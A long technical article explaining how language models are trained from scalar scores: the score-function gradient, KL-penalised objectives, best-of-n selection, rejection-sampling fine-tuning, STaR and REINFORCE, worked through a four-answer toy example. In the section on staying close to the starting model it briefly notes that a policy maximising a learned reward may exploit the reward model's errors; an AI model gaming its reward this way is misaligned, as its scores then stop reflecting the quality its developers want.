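# Policy improvement over text outputs with non-differentiable rewards

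## Improving a text generator when only a score comes back

Policy improvement over text outputs means training a text generator to earn higher scores when those scores are the only training signal. The generator is a language model, which writes one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process until it draws an end marker or the text reaches a length limit. A test suite, a second model or a person assigns the text a numerical score only after it is finished.

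*RLAX* (2025), which describes a large training system, gives a small example. The prompt asks for a Python program that outputs the sum of the integers from 1 to 100. A Python interpreter runs the model's program, and the answer counts as correct if it is 5050. A program that stops one integer short prints 4950 and scores zero, the same as a program that crashes, so the score doesn't show that the first program was one character away from being correct.

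### The basic quantities

Write x for the prompt and y for the output, meaning the whole text that the model produces for that prompt, including any written reasoning before the final answer. The other names come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with learning from rewards. The *policy* π(y | x) is the probability that the model produces y when given x. It depends on the model's weights θ, the numbers that training adjusts. The *reward* R(x, y) is the score that the output receives. A program or procedure that checks outputs is a *verifier*, and its reward is often just 0 or 1. One sampled output is a *rollout*; if the model works with tools or a simulated environment, the rollout is the whole interaction. The quantity to increase is the expected reward,

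J(θ) = E[R(x, y)], with x drawn from a collection of prompts and y drawn from π(y | x),

as Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, define it. Policy improvement is any change that raises J.

J is an average, so it can go up while results on some prompts get worse. There are too many possible outputs to compute J exactly, so in practice one estimates it by averaging the rewards of sampled outputs. This estimate is noisy. For a model that succeeds 20% of the time, 100 rollouts give a standard error of four percentage points. Telling a model with a 20% success rate from one with 22% with any confidence takes more than 3,000 rollouts from each.

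A toy case is small enough to work out by hand. One prompt has four possible answers, and the *reference policy*, the model before any improvement, gives them these probabilities:

| Answer | Probability | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | −0.20 |
| B | 0.30 | 0 | −0.20 |
| C | 0.15 | 1 | +0.80 |
| D | 0.05 | 1 | +0.80 |

The expected reward is 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20. This is the *value* of the prompt, the average reward when the policy continues from there. The *advantage* of an answer is its reward minus that value, so a correct answer has an advantage of 0.80 and a wrong one has an advantage of -0.20. To improve the policy, we move probability from the first two rows to the last two. With a real model, we don't have such a table and see only sampled answers. In this example, one in five of them would be correct on average.

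### Where the derivative stops

Backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, works backwards through a calculation to find how a small change in each weight would change the loss. Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015) point out in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* that it suffices only when the loss is a deterministic, differentiable function of the weights. Training a text generator on scores breaks that condition in two places.

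Sampling a token causes the first of the two breaks in the chain of derivatives. Suppose the program draws an answer in the toy case by picking a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.50 gives A, one from 0.50 to 0.80 gives B, and so on, so 0.62 gives B. If a small change in the weights raises A's probability to 0.51, 0.62 still gives B and the reward is still 0, so the derivative of the reward is zero. Once A's probability passes 0.62, the answer jumps to A. The same holds for every token of a long text. Everything else inside the model is smooth. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) notes that attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier positions, carries derivatives from one position to another, and that the chain breaks only where the model samples.

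The scoring procedure is also an obstacle. No program lies halfway between one that sums to 99 and one that sums to 100, so the interpreter's result has no gradient. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) met the same problem in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* with BLEU, a translation metric that counts the word sequences a translation shares with a human reference. A person's star rating has no formula to differentiate.

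A learned reward model, a network trained to predict human preferences, is differentiable, unlike a reward that returns only a score. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026) therefore separates methods that backpropagate through the reward model from methods that use only its scores. Methods that backpropagate still cannot differentiate through the sampled token, so they usually give the reward model a continuous stand-in for it. The stand-in differs from the discrete text that the generator finally produces, and the mismatch is largest when the generator is unsure which token to choose. Ranzato and colleagues also used a continuous stand-in, passing a weighted blend of the most likely next words to the next generation step. This made generation differentiable, but the loss still compared one word at a time with a reference text.

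The way round both breaks is to differentiate the expected reward and leave the single reward alone. In the toy case J is simply π(C) + π(D), a smooth function of the weights even though no individual draw is. Its gradient is

∇J = E[R(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x)],

which Schulman and colleagues call the score-function estimator. It needs the value of the reward at sampled outputs and never its derivative, and it remains valid when the outputs are discrete and the reward jumps. The price is noise. Where both approaches apply, the score-function estimate tends to vary more from sample to sample than a derivative taken through the calculation, and its variance grows with the number of sampled quantities. A text of ten thousand tokens has a great many.

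### One action or many

In the bandit view, one of two ways researchers describe the problem, the whole output is a single action. The name comes from the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. A gambler who pulls one arm sees what it pays but learns nothing about the other arms. *RAPID* (2025), a training method for small language models, uses this formulation, with the prompt as the situation and the complete generation as the action. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), explains that it fits because the next prompt comes from a dataset whatever the model wrote, and the score covers the response as a whole.

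In the sequential view, each token is an action, and the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far. Choosing a token appends it to the state, and every reward is zero except the one for the end marker, which is R(x, y). A partial output also has a value, which *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) defines as the expected final reward from that state onward. Suppose that in the toy case answers A and C begin with one token, and B and D with another. After the A/C token the chance of success is 0.15/0.65, about 0.23, and after the B/D token it is 0.05/0.35, about 0.14. Since the value at the start was 0.20, the A/C token has an advantage of about +0.03 and the B/D token about −0.06. In either case, the outcome still depends mostly on later tokens. If the text becomes C, the remaining tokens have a combined advantage of about 0.77, which added to the first token's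 0.03 gives the 0.80 in the table.

The two views look as if they should lead to different training, but with a single reward at the end they give the same basic gradient. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of an output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log π(y | x) = Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁).

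The bandit gradient for one sampled output is the reward R times the gradient of the left-hand side. The sequential gradient multiplies the gradient of each token's term on the right-hand side by the total reward from that token onward, then adds the results. When the only reward comes at the end, that total is R for every token, so R factors out and the two gradients are identical.

In *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, Jang (2026) retracted his earlier statement that the many-step formulation has higher variance than the bandit one. The variance he had in mind grows with the length of the output under either formulation. The two differ when rewards arrive before the end of the text. Suppose three tokens receive rewards of 0, 1 and 0. The bandit gradient multiplies all three terms by the total, 1, whereas the many-step gradient multiplies the third by 0, because the third token came after the reward.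 Jang's correction explains that dropping past rewards lowers the variance. He adds that reliable per-token rewards are hard to obtain for language models, which is why laboratories mostly score the whole text.

The choice between a bandit and a sequential framing also affects how the code computes the advantage. Bandit-style code computes one advantage per output and copies it to every token. Sequential code typically trains a *critic*, a model that predicts value, and uses it to compute a separate advantage for each token. Both usually omit discounting, which gives later rewards less weight. Lambert observes that there is no principled reason to shrink the credit of early tokens when the score applies to the complete response, though he expects discounting may matter again where models take real multi-step actions such as browsing or running code.

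### Early evidence from machine translation

Machine translation was an early test of how much a text generator can learn from scores alone. In *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation*, Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy (2016) took a French-to-English system built on European Parliament proceedings and adapted it to news commentary. For each sentence, the system sampled one translation from its own list of candidates and received one score, calculated with BLEU against a human translation it never saw. Its test score rose by 1.26 BLEU points, just under half of the 2.75-point gap between the original system and one tuned directly on news translations.

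The next year Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, did the same with a neural network and gained much more: 4.08 points on news commentary and 5.89 on TED talks. The gain on news was two-thirds of the gain from continued training on the human translations themselves. Training on scores also lowered the system's results on its original parliamentary text by only about two points, compared with almost five for training on the news translations.

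In *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017) treated translation as a sequence of decisions, used a critic, and tested how well training works when the scores are as flawed as real people's ratings. They calculated that a twenty-token sentence over a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10^94 possible outputs, of which the system can try only one. After a single pass, quality on unseen sentences rose by 1.82 BLEU points for German and 0.86 for Chinese. When they rounded every score to 0 or 1, the translations produced during training still improved by at least a point on their sentence-level measure. Random noise as large as the disagreement among human raters reduced the gain by about 30%.

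In all three experiments, the scores came from hidden reference translations rather than human ratings, and the metrics were similar to those later used for evaluation. The results therefore show that a model can learn from a score alone, but not how well that score reflects what readers want. All three experiments also started with a trained translation model. A policy that never produces a decent translation never gets a useful score, and Ranzato and colleagues had already warned that the space of possible texts makes learning from a random start extremely difficult.

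### Staying close to the starting model

If a good starting model is so valuable, training should avoid wrecking it. There is a further reason for caution when the reward is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the quality actually wanted: *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy which maximises a learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. The usual remedy subtracts a penalty for distance from the reference policy. Training then maximises

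E[R(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the KL divergence is the average of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) over outputs drawn from the new policy π. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the new one favours outputs that the old one found unlikely. The coefficient β, in the phrase of *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), "prices movement away from the reference distribution".

For any β above zero this problem has an exact solution:

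π_β(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Each output's new probability is its old probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, rescaled by Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (2025) derives this formula by moving the reward inside the logarithm, which turns the objective into β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_β). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π_β, so π_β is the unique optimum.

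In the toy case with β = 0.5, reweighting multiplies the probability of each correct answer by exp(2), about 7.39, and of each wrong answer by 1. After rescaling, A, B, C and D have probabilities of about 0.22, 0.13, 0.49 and 0.16, and the success rate rises from 20% to about 65%. C is still three times as likely as D, because reweighting preserves the ratio between answers with equal rewards. A policy that always answered C would earn the full reward of 1, but the penalty for its KL divergence of 1.90 would reduce the objective to 0.05, compared with 0.20 for the unchanged model and 0.41 for the optimum.

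The optimal policy succeeds 40% of the time at β = 1 and almost always at β = 0.1. At β = 0 there is no KL penalty and every mixture of C and D is equally good, so the objective doesn't determine which one training reaches. Lambert reports that KL penalties have become less common as verifiable rewards have spread, and that many reasoning systems turn them off entirely.

The formula also shows how hard it is to make rare successes common. If the reference policy finds a correct answer once in a million tries, the optimal policy finds one half the time only when β falls to about 0.07. An answer with probability zero under the reference policy stays at zero for every β. For a real model, computing π_β directly is impractical because Z(x) requires scoring every possible text. Training instead approaches π_β by repeatedly sampling outputs, scoring them and adjusting the weights.

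### What to change

Expected reward describes a single attempt. For a user who can afford several, the relevant figure is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k sampled outputs is correct. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

The toy model's 20% success rate gives a pass@k of 36% at k = 2, 59% at k = 4 and 89% at k = 10. For a set of prompts, pass@k has to be computed for each prompt before averaging. A model that solves one prompt 40% of the time and another never also averages 20%, but its pass@10 is just under 50%, because more attempts never solve the second prompt. When c of n samples are correct, plugging c/n into the formula underestimates pass@k on average. The unbiased estimate is one minus the fraction of k-sized subsets of the samples that contain no correct output.

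The least invasive option is best-of-n, which leaves the model unchanged, samples n outputs, scores them and keeps the best. With a perfect verifier, its success rate is exactly pass@n, so two samples raise the toy model's success rate to 36%. But every request then requires n generations and n checks, and the verifier must be available whenever the model is used.

Changing the prompt means searching for wording that gets better outputs from the same weights. This requires a scorer and a set of trial questions only during the search, and it works even on a model available only through a paid API. Changing the weights requires access to them and usually many rollouts, but the trained model then gives better outputs in a single sample, including on requests that no verifier will check. A small team with a good test suite and a rented model will normally begin with selection, while a company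 that answers millions of requests a day with its own model has reason to pay for training once.

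## Sampling several outputs and keeping the best

Best-of-n returns the highest-scoring of n independent samples and breaks ties at random. Only the order of the scores matters, so doubling every reward or taking its logarithm doesn't change which sample is chosen. A reward model therefore works even if its scores are not comparable between prompts.

In the toy case, best-of-4 raises the success rate from 0.20 to 0.59, the model's pass@4, and changes the probabilities of the four answers as follows:

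| Answer | Reward | Reference policy | Best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| B | 0 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| C | 1 | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| D | 1 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

Selection has multiplied the probability of each correct answer by 2.95 and of each wrong one by 0.51. The KL-penalised optimum also multiplies the probabilities of all correct answers by one factor and of all wrong answers by another, and it gives exactly the same distribution when β is about 0.57. So with pass/fail rewards, choosing n is equivalent to choosing β, but selection doesn't require changing the model's weights.

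### How far selection moves the policy

Many papers calculate the KL divergence between best-of-n and the reference policy as log n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 4 this gives 0.64 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The true value in the toy case is

0.59 · log(0.59/0.20) + 0.41 · log(0.41/0.80) ≈ 0.36.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the common expression is only an upper bound. Each draw can be given a rank between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the reference policy's outputs that it beats, with a random number to separate ties. The rank of a single draw is uniform. The highest of n ranks, u, has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, and its KL divergence from the uniform distribution is exactly the common expression, log n − (n − 1)/n. But best-of-n returns a text, and many ranks lead to the same text. In the toy case,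 every rank above 0.80 leads to C or D. Going from ranks to texts discards detail, which can't increase the KL divergence, so the divergence between the text distributions is at most the divergence between the rank distributions.

The bound is nearly exact when all rewards differ and each output is so improbable that n draws rarely repeat one. Beirami and colleagues show that the gap between the bound and the true divergence is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely output. With a pass/fail reward, the gap remains even for long texts because many outputs tie. The toy policy's divergence never exceeds log 5, about 1.61, but the bound is already 3.62 at n = 100. Plots of reward against KL that relied on the bound have therefore overstated how far best-of-n moves from the reference policy, making it look worse in comparisons with training.

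Beirami and colleagues also show that the win rate is at most n/(n + 1). The win rate is the probability that the selected output scores higher than a fresh draw from the reference policy, counting a tie as half a win. If the program draws n + 1 outputs, gives n of them to best-of-n and treats the last as the fresh draw, then by symmetry the highest-scoring output is among the n with probability n/(n + 1). For n = 4 the bound is 80%, but ties reduce the toy policy's win rate to 70%, and even with unlimited n it would reach only 90%.

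### When best-of-n is optimal

With a perfect verifier, best-of-n returns a correct output whenever one of the n samples is correct, so no other rule for choosing among those samples can beat it. With an imperfect reward model, whether another rule can beat it depends on the objective, and two theoretical analyses reach opposite conclusions.

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) measure how far a method's expected true reward falls short of that of some better policy. They assume that the reward model has a mean squared error of ε² on the reference policy's outputs, and that the ratio of the better policy's probabilities to the reference policy's is moderate on average over the better policy's outputs. Under these assumptions, the shortfall is proportional to ε for the best possible method, but can be proportional to ε^(2/3) for best-of-n, even with the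 ideal n. For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, that is 0.046 instead of 0.01. Best-of-n can do worse because n must be large to find good outputs but small to avoid rare ones that the reward model overrates. If the probability ratio is bounded for every output, which is a much stricter assumption, best-of-n with a well-chosen n reaches the optimal rate up to a logarithmic factor.

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) judge best-of-n by its win rate. They measure the reward model's error by how often it ranks two of the reference policy's outputs in the wrong order, which is closer to how developers train such models. Under these two choices, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

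The results don't contradict each other. The unfavourable cases for expected reward depend on large errors in a few rare outputs, whereas a win rate counts a disastrous output as one lost comparison, the same as a narrow defeat. A system that slightly improves 99 answers in 100 and ruins the other has a win rate of 99%, but its average reward may be lower than before. Win rate is a sensible criterion for chat replies, where people can say which of two they prefer but have no natural scale for quality. Expected reward is better where mistakes cost money or cause damage, because the size of the mistakes matters. For pass/fail rewards, the two criteria agree up to a constant factor, and tuned best-of-n is optimal under both. Sriraman and Block add that in the experiments by Huang and colleagues, tuned best-of-n mostly did better than the more complicated method proposed to replace it. Under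 either criterion, though, too large an n makes results worse when the reward is faulty.

### Diminishing returns

If each sample succeeds with probability p, the nth sample adds p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ to the chance of success. In the toy case, the first adds 20 percentage points, the second 16, and the tenth fewer than three. Additional samples also yield smaller gains when rewards are graded. If rewards are normally distributed, the expected best of ten is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.51 for the best of 100 and 3.24 for the best of 1,000. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives the general rule that the expected maximum grows roughly like the square root of 2 log n.

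When problems vary in difficulty, repeated sampling solves them more slowly than the average success rate suggests. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled repeatedly from a coding model on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues that unit tests can check. The model solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt per issue and 56% with 250, counting an issue as solved if any attempt succeeded. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. If every issue had been equally hard, ten attempts per issue would have solved 82% of them, and 250 would have solved practically all.

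*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2025) explains the difference. On any one problem, the failure rate falls exponentially with the number of attempts k. But if a collection has many problems with success rates near zero, those problems come to dominate the average failure rate, which then falls only as a power of k. For a problem with a success rate of 0.5, seven attempts bring the failure rate below 1%. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a single attempt still succeeds half the time on average, but the average failure rate after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), so reaching 1% takes 99 attempts. The average success rate alone is therefore a poor basis for choosing how many outputs to sample.

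### Choosing n

Suppose a correct output is worth 50 times what it costs to generate and check one sample. When all samples have to run at the same time, another one is worth adding as long as p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ exceeds 1/50:

| Success rate per sample | Best n | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2 | 99% |
| 0.20 | 11 | 91% |
| 0.05 | 18 | 60% |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0% |

Easy prompts need few samples, and nearly hopeless ones don't justify any. The most spending goes to prompts that are hard but within reach.

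If a verifier can check each output as it arrives, sampling one at a time and stopping at the first success is cheaper. This takes 1/p samples on average, or five in the toy case. Beirami and colleagues find that sampling until the reward passes a threshold makes better use of compute, whereas best-of-n gives a higher win rate for the same KL divergence. In practice p is unknown, and each failure lowers the estimate of it. If all values of p seemed equally likely at the start, the estimated chance that the next sample succeeds after k straight failures is 1/(k + 2). At the prices above, a rule that compares only the next sample's price with its expected value stops sampling after 48 failures.

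Sampling one at a time also keeps the user waiting. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, propose a compromise for graded rewards with at most two batches. The program draws the first batch and measures how long it took, which helps predict the delay of a second. It draws the second only if the expected improvement exceeds the cost of the extra samples plus the cost of waiting. To make rewards comparable between prompts, the method converts each one to a percentile among the outputs that the model would give to that prompt. If the best output so far is at percentile u, written as a fraction, then m more samples raise the expected percentile of the best by

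(1 − u) − (1 − uᵐ⁺¹)/(m + 1).

Four more samples raise the best output by an average of 6.6 percentile points when the best so far is at the 80th percentile, but by only 0.5 when it is at the 95th. In simulations, the method matched the reward of ordinary best-of-n with less sampling and delay combined.

The choice of model matters as well as n. In 2024 Brown and colleagues found that five attempts per issue from the cheap DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 29.6% of the SWE-bench Lite issues for $10.80 in total. Single attempts solved 24.0% for $39 with GPT-4o and 26.7% for $51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those prices are long out of date, but the calculation is easy to repeat with current ones.

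### The comparison that training has to win

Best-of-n is easy to run correctly, so it is a good baseline for more elaborate methods. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends comparing every reinforcement learning method with best-of-n at the same compute budget, which has to cover both training and use. Suppose training takes as much compute as three million samples and raises the toy model's single-sample success rate to 0.59. Best-of-4 reaches the same rate with three extra samples per request, so training uses less total compute only after a million requests.

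The number of samples needed to match a trained model varies enormously by task. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) compares early and later checkpoints of a model trained by reinforcement learning to write code that draws pictures. Extrapolating from fitted lines suggests that the early checkpoint would need between a million and a hundred million samples to match the later ones, which is far too many to be practical. Only the order of magnitude of this estimate is informative. For mathematics, the paper cites an earlier estimate of 100 to 1,000 samples.

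### Training on the kept outputs

Best-of-n must generate n samples for every request, whereas rejection-sampling fine-tuning does the extra sampling during training. It samples several outputs for each training prompt, keeps the ones that pass the verifier, and trains the model to predict them token by token, just as it would with human-written outputs. The improved model can then produce the next round of samples. If the toy model learned to perfectly imitate an unlimited supply of its own correct answers, it would give C 75% of the time and D 25%, so a single sample would always be correct.

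*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced an early version called the Self-Taught Reasoner. It starts with the six-billion-weight model GPT-J, a few worked examples, and a large set of questions with answers but no explanations. In each round, the model writes its reasoning and an answer to every question. The program keeps the texts with correct answers and uses them to fine-tune the original GPT-J, rather than the latest version, to limit overfitting. The new model then answers all the questions again. With a reward of 0 or 1, the loop approximates a policy gradient, in which outputs with zero reward also contribute nothing to the update.

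The loop stalls when the model can't answer any of the remaining questions, because the program keeps none of its outputs for them. Zelikman and colleagues therefore added a step they call rationalisation. For each failed question, the program puts the correct answer in the prompt as a hint and asks the model to justify it. If the model then reaches that answer, the program removes the hint and adds the text to the training set. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, fine-tuning GPT-J on the answers alone gave 60.0% accuracy. STaR reached 68.8% without hints and 72.5% with them, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned model thirty times as large. On grade-school mathematics the hints helped less, raising accuracy from 10.1% to 10.7%.

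The filter checks only the answer, not the reasoning. Suppose a model knows the answer to a quarter of a set of five-option questions and guesses the rest. It gets 40% right, and more than a third of the texts the filter keeps are lucky guesses with worthless explanations. With yes/no questions, the share is 60%. Zelikman and colleagues found that sampling with more randomness produced more correct answers from bad reasoning. The method also requires a model with some initial ability. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, failed to improve with it even on arithmetic.

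Easy prompts also supply most of the kept outputs. With four samples each, a prompt with a success rate of 0.90 contributes 3.6 kept outputs on average and one with a rate of 0.05 contributes 0.2, even though the model has far more to learn from the second. Many of the kept outputs are also near copies. In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) drew 100 solutions to each training question and kept one for each distinct list of equations. The 7-billion-weight LLaMA model produced 53 correct solutions per question, but only about five were distinct, and training on them raised its test accuracy from 35.9% to 41.7%. The 33-billion-weight model was correct 89 times in 100 but produced fewer than three distinct solutions, and its accuracy did not improve. Pooling the solutions of several models raised the 7-billion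 model's accuracy to 49.3%, so its own solutions had lacked variety.

The number of prompts that yield at least one kept output is worth checking before training. In *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026), a model had to reorder a list of items so that the right one came first. Eight samples per prompt gave an acceptable output for only 1,940 of 6,000 prompts, and no fine-tuned checkpoint of the 1.7-billion-weight model beat the model it started from. A single good run is weak evidence, since scores can vary with the random seed. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), one recipe scored 60.1% on the easier problems with one seed and 55.7% with another.

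### What the failures would have added

Training only on successes discards every wrong answer, which is four samples in five at the toy model's success rate. The discarded samples contain information. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) finds that a mathematics model makes a wider range of mistakes on harder problems, where the filter discards the most samples.

*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared repeated rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which trains only on successful outputs, with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which scores each output against others for the same prompt and so also learns from the worse ones. Across three mathematics benchmarks, a 7-billion-weight model averaged 23.6% before training, 52.3% after rejection-sampling fine-tuning and 56.3% after GRPO. Correcting for slightly outdated samples raised the rejection-sampling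 result to 56.1%.

The corrected version learned faster than GRPO for about the first 100 rounds, but then slowed while GRPO kept improving. Xiong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to a rapid fall in entropy, a measure of how varied the model's choices are. A model that keeps writing the same solutions stops finding new ones. Small samples can cause this loss of variety by chance. In the toy model, a batch of four draws contains C 48% of the time and D only 19%. Whenever C appears without D, training raises C's probability partly by lowering D's, so the next batch is even less likely to contain D.

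Training only on successes can work much worse for smaller models. *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026) reports that it made a model with half a billion parameters collapse within 20 steps, with its rewards and the length of its answers falling sharply. On a number puzzle, models trained this way gave answers without any reasoning, while training with GRPO remained stable and the models learned to recheck their work.

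But not every failure is useful. When Xiong and colleagues trained a model using a simple policy gradient, with rewards of +1 for correct outputs and −1 for wrong ones, they got a large improvement by dropping the prompts on which every sample had failed. On those prompts, training had only pushed the model away from its own attempts, with no correct output to move it towards.

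## Estimating a gradient from sampled text

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning and GRPO both use a handful of sampled texts to estimate which way to move the weights. The estimate goes back to the score-function formula, which takes only a few lines to derive. For a single prompt, the expected reward is a sum over all possible outputs:

J = Σ π(y | x) · R(x, y).

Changing the weights changes the probabilities, but the reward of any given text stays the same. The gradient therefore acts only on π:

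∇J = Σ R(x, y) · ∇π(y | x).

This is exact, but it runs over every possible text, and its terms lack the probability weights that would let a few samples stand in for the whole sum. Multiplying and dividing each term by π(y | x) supplies them:

∇J = Σ π(y | x) · R(x, y) · ∇π(y | x)/π(y | x).

By the rule for differentiating a logarithm, the last factor equals ∇ log π(y | x), so the sum is an average over outputs drawn from the policy:

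∇J = E[R(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x)].

Williams published the resulting training method, REINFORCE, in 1992, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* credits work on language models with reviving interest in it. The program samples a text, obtains its score, adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens, multiplies the sum by the score and backpropagates. The score is a constant in this calculation, so it can come from a code interpreter or a person.

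The derivation's only assumption about the reward is that it does not depend on the policy's weights. *REAL* (2026), which presents a method for training language models as judges, states this assumption explicitly. A model that grades its own outputs with the weights being trained breaks the assumption, and the formula then misses a term, E[∇R]. A KL penalty subtracted from the reward also depends on the weights, but its extra term is proportional to E[∇ log π], which is zero because the probabilities always sum to one.

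### One step in the toy case

Suppose the weights of the toy model are just four scores, or *logits*, one per answer. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total. Raising an answer's logit by a small amount raises the log-probability of that answer at the rate 1 − π(a) and lowers that of every other answer at the rate π(a). Averaging over the four answers gives the exact gradient for each logit, π(a)(R(a) − J). The table compares it with the estimates from single samples:

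| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient | −0.10 | −0.06 | +0.12 | +0.04 |
| Sample is A or B (80% of draws) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sample is C (15%) | −0.50 | −0.30 | +0.85 | −0.05 |
| Sample is D (5%) | −0.50 | −0.30 | −0.15 | +0.95 |

The estimates average to the true gradient, although no single sample gives it exactly. For D, the average is 0.15 × (−0.05) + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.04. Most successful draws lower D's logit slightly even though D is correct, but the rare draws of D raise it enough to outweigh those decreases.

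For C's logit, the standard deviation of a single estimate is 0.31, about two and a half times the gradient. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the gradient takes about 660 samples for C and 2,700 for D. Subtracting a baseline from the reward reduces this noise.

A step of size 1 along the exact gradient raises the success rate from 20% to about 23%. It also raises the ratio of C to D from 3 to 3.25, because an answer's gradient is proportional to its current probability. The KL-penalised optimum keeps the ratio at 3. Gradient ascent on these logits favours the more common of two equally good answers, even without sampling noise.

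### Imitating the successes

With rewards of 0 and 1 and no baseline, failed samples drop out of the estimate. If K of N samples succeed, what remains is

(1/N) Σ R(x, yᵢ) · ∇ log π(yᵢ | x) = (K/N) · (average of ∇ log π over the K successes).

The average on the right is the gradient for supervised learning on the successes, and it would be the same if a person had written those texts. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) and *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both prove this identity. In the toy case, dividing the exact gradient by the success rate of 0.20 gives −0.50, −0.30, +0.60 and +0.20. These are the probabilities among successes (0, 0, 0.75 and 0.25) minus the current probabilities, so the supervised update moves the model directly towards its own successes.

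The factor K/N only changes the step size when there is one prompt, but it changes the objective when there are many. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows that REINFORCE maximises the average success probability p, whereas averaging over each prompt's successes approximately maximises the average of log p. Using log p multiplies a prompt's gradient by 1/p, which is 100 for a prompt with a 1% success rate and 1.1 for one with 90%. With four samples per prompt, the factor of 100 shrinks to 3.9, because most batches for the hard prompt contain no success and training skips them. Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer the logarithm. A sufficiently flexible model that maximised either objective would answer every prompt correctly.

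The equivalence also holds only for the first step after sampling. REINFORCE then needs new outputs from the changed policy, but supervised training can take many more steps on the successes it already has. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that a model that imitates those successes exactly can't have a lower success rate than before. It also shows that the relative improvement from each token choice equals the variance of the success probability across the possible tokens, divided by the square of its mean. In the toy case, where A and C share the more promising first token, imitation raises that token's probability from 0.65 to 0.75, and this change alone raises the success rate by 4.4%, from 0.200 to 0.209.

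Imitating successful choices barely changes the policy when all the choices succeed about equally often. Russo's example is a slot machine with two arms that pay 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. A gambler who starts by pulling each equally often and then imitates the successful pulls raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, which is 1% of the possible gain. A text generator could face the same problem if the judge's verdicts were mostly luck. Russo's guarantee assumes exact imitation, so it doesn't cover errors from a small sample or an imperfect fit.

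Penalising failures is less safe than dropping them. If a failed output has a reward of −1 and training keeps reusing it, training can improve the objective without limit by pushing that output's log-probability towards minus infinity. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) observes that dropping the failures gives the objective an upper bound, which keeps training stable.

If all N samples fail, the update is zero. Davis and Recht point out that no refinement of the policy gradient avoids this when neither the model nor its developer can produce a correct answer.

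### MIXER and the need for a good start

Ranzato and colleagues faced this problem in 2015, when text generators were small recurrent networks. Researchers usually trained a network to predict the next word of a human text from the words before it. When generating, the network had to continue from its own words, so its mistakes accumulated. REINFORCE trained the network on its own outputs and could use the evaluation metric as the reward, but Ranzato and colleagues never got the method to converge from a random start in reasonable time.

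The MIXER method (Mixed Incremental Cross-Entropy Reinforce) began with ordinary supervised training, which reduced the network's perplexity, roughly the number of words it was choosing between, from about 10,000 to about 50. Training then switched to REINFORCE for the last two or three words of each text and remained supervised for the rest. Later stages extended REINFORCE to earlier words until it covered the whole text. The reward was BLEU for translation and image captions, and ROUGE-2 for summaries. ROUGE-2 measures how many of the word pairs in a human summary also appear in the generated one.

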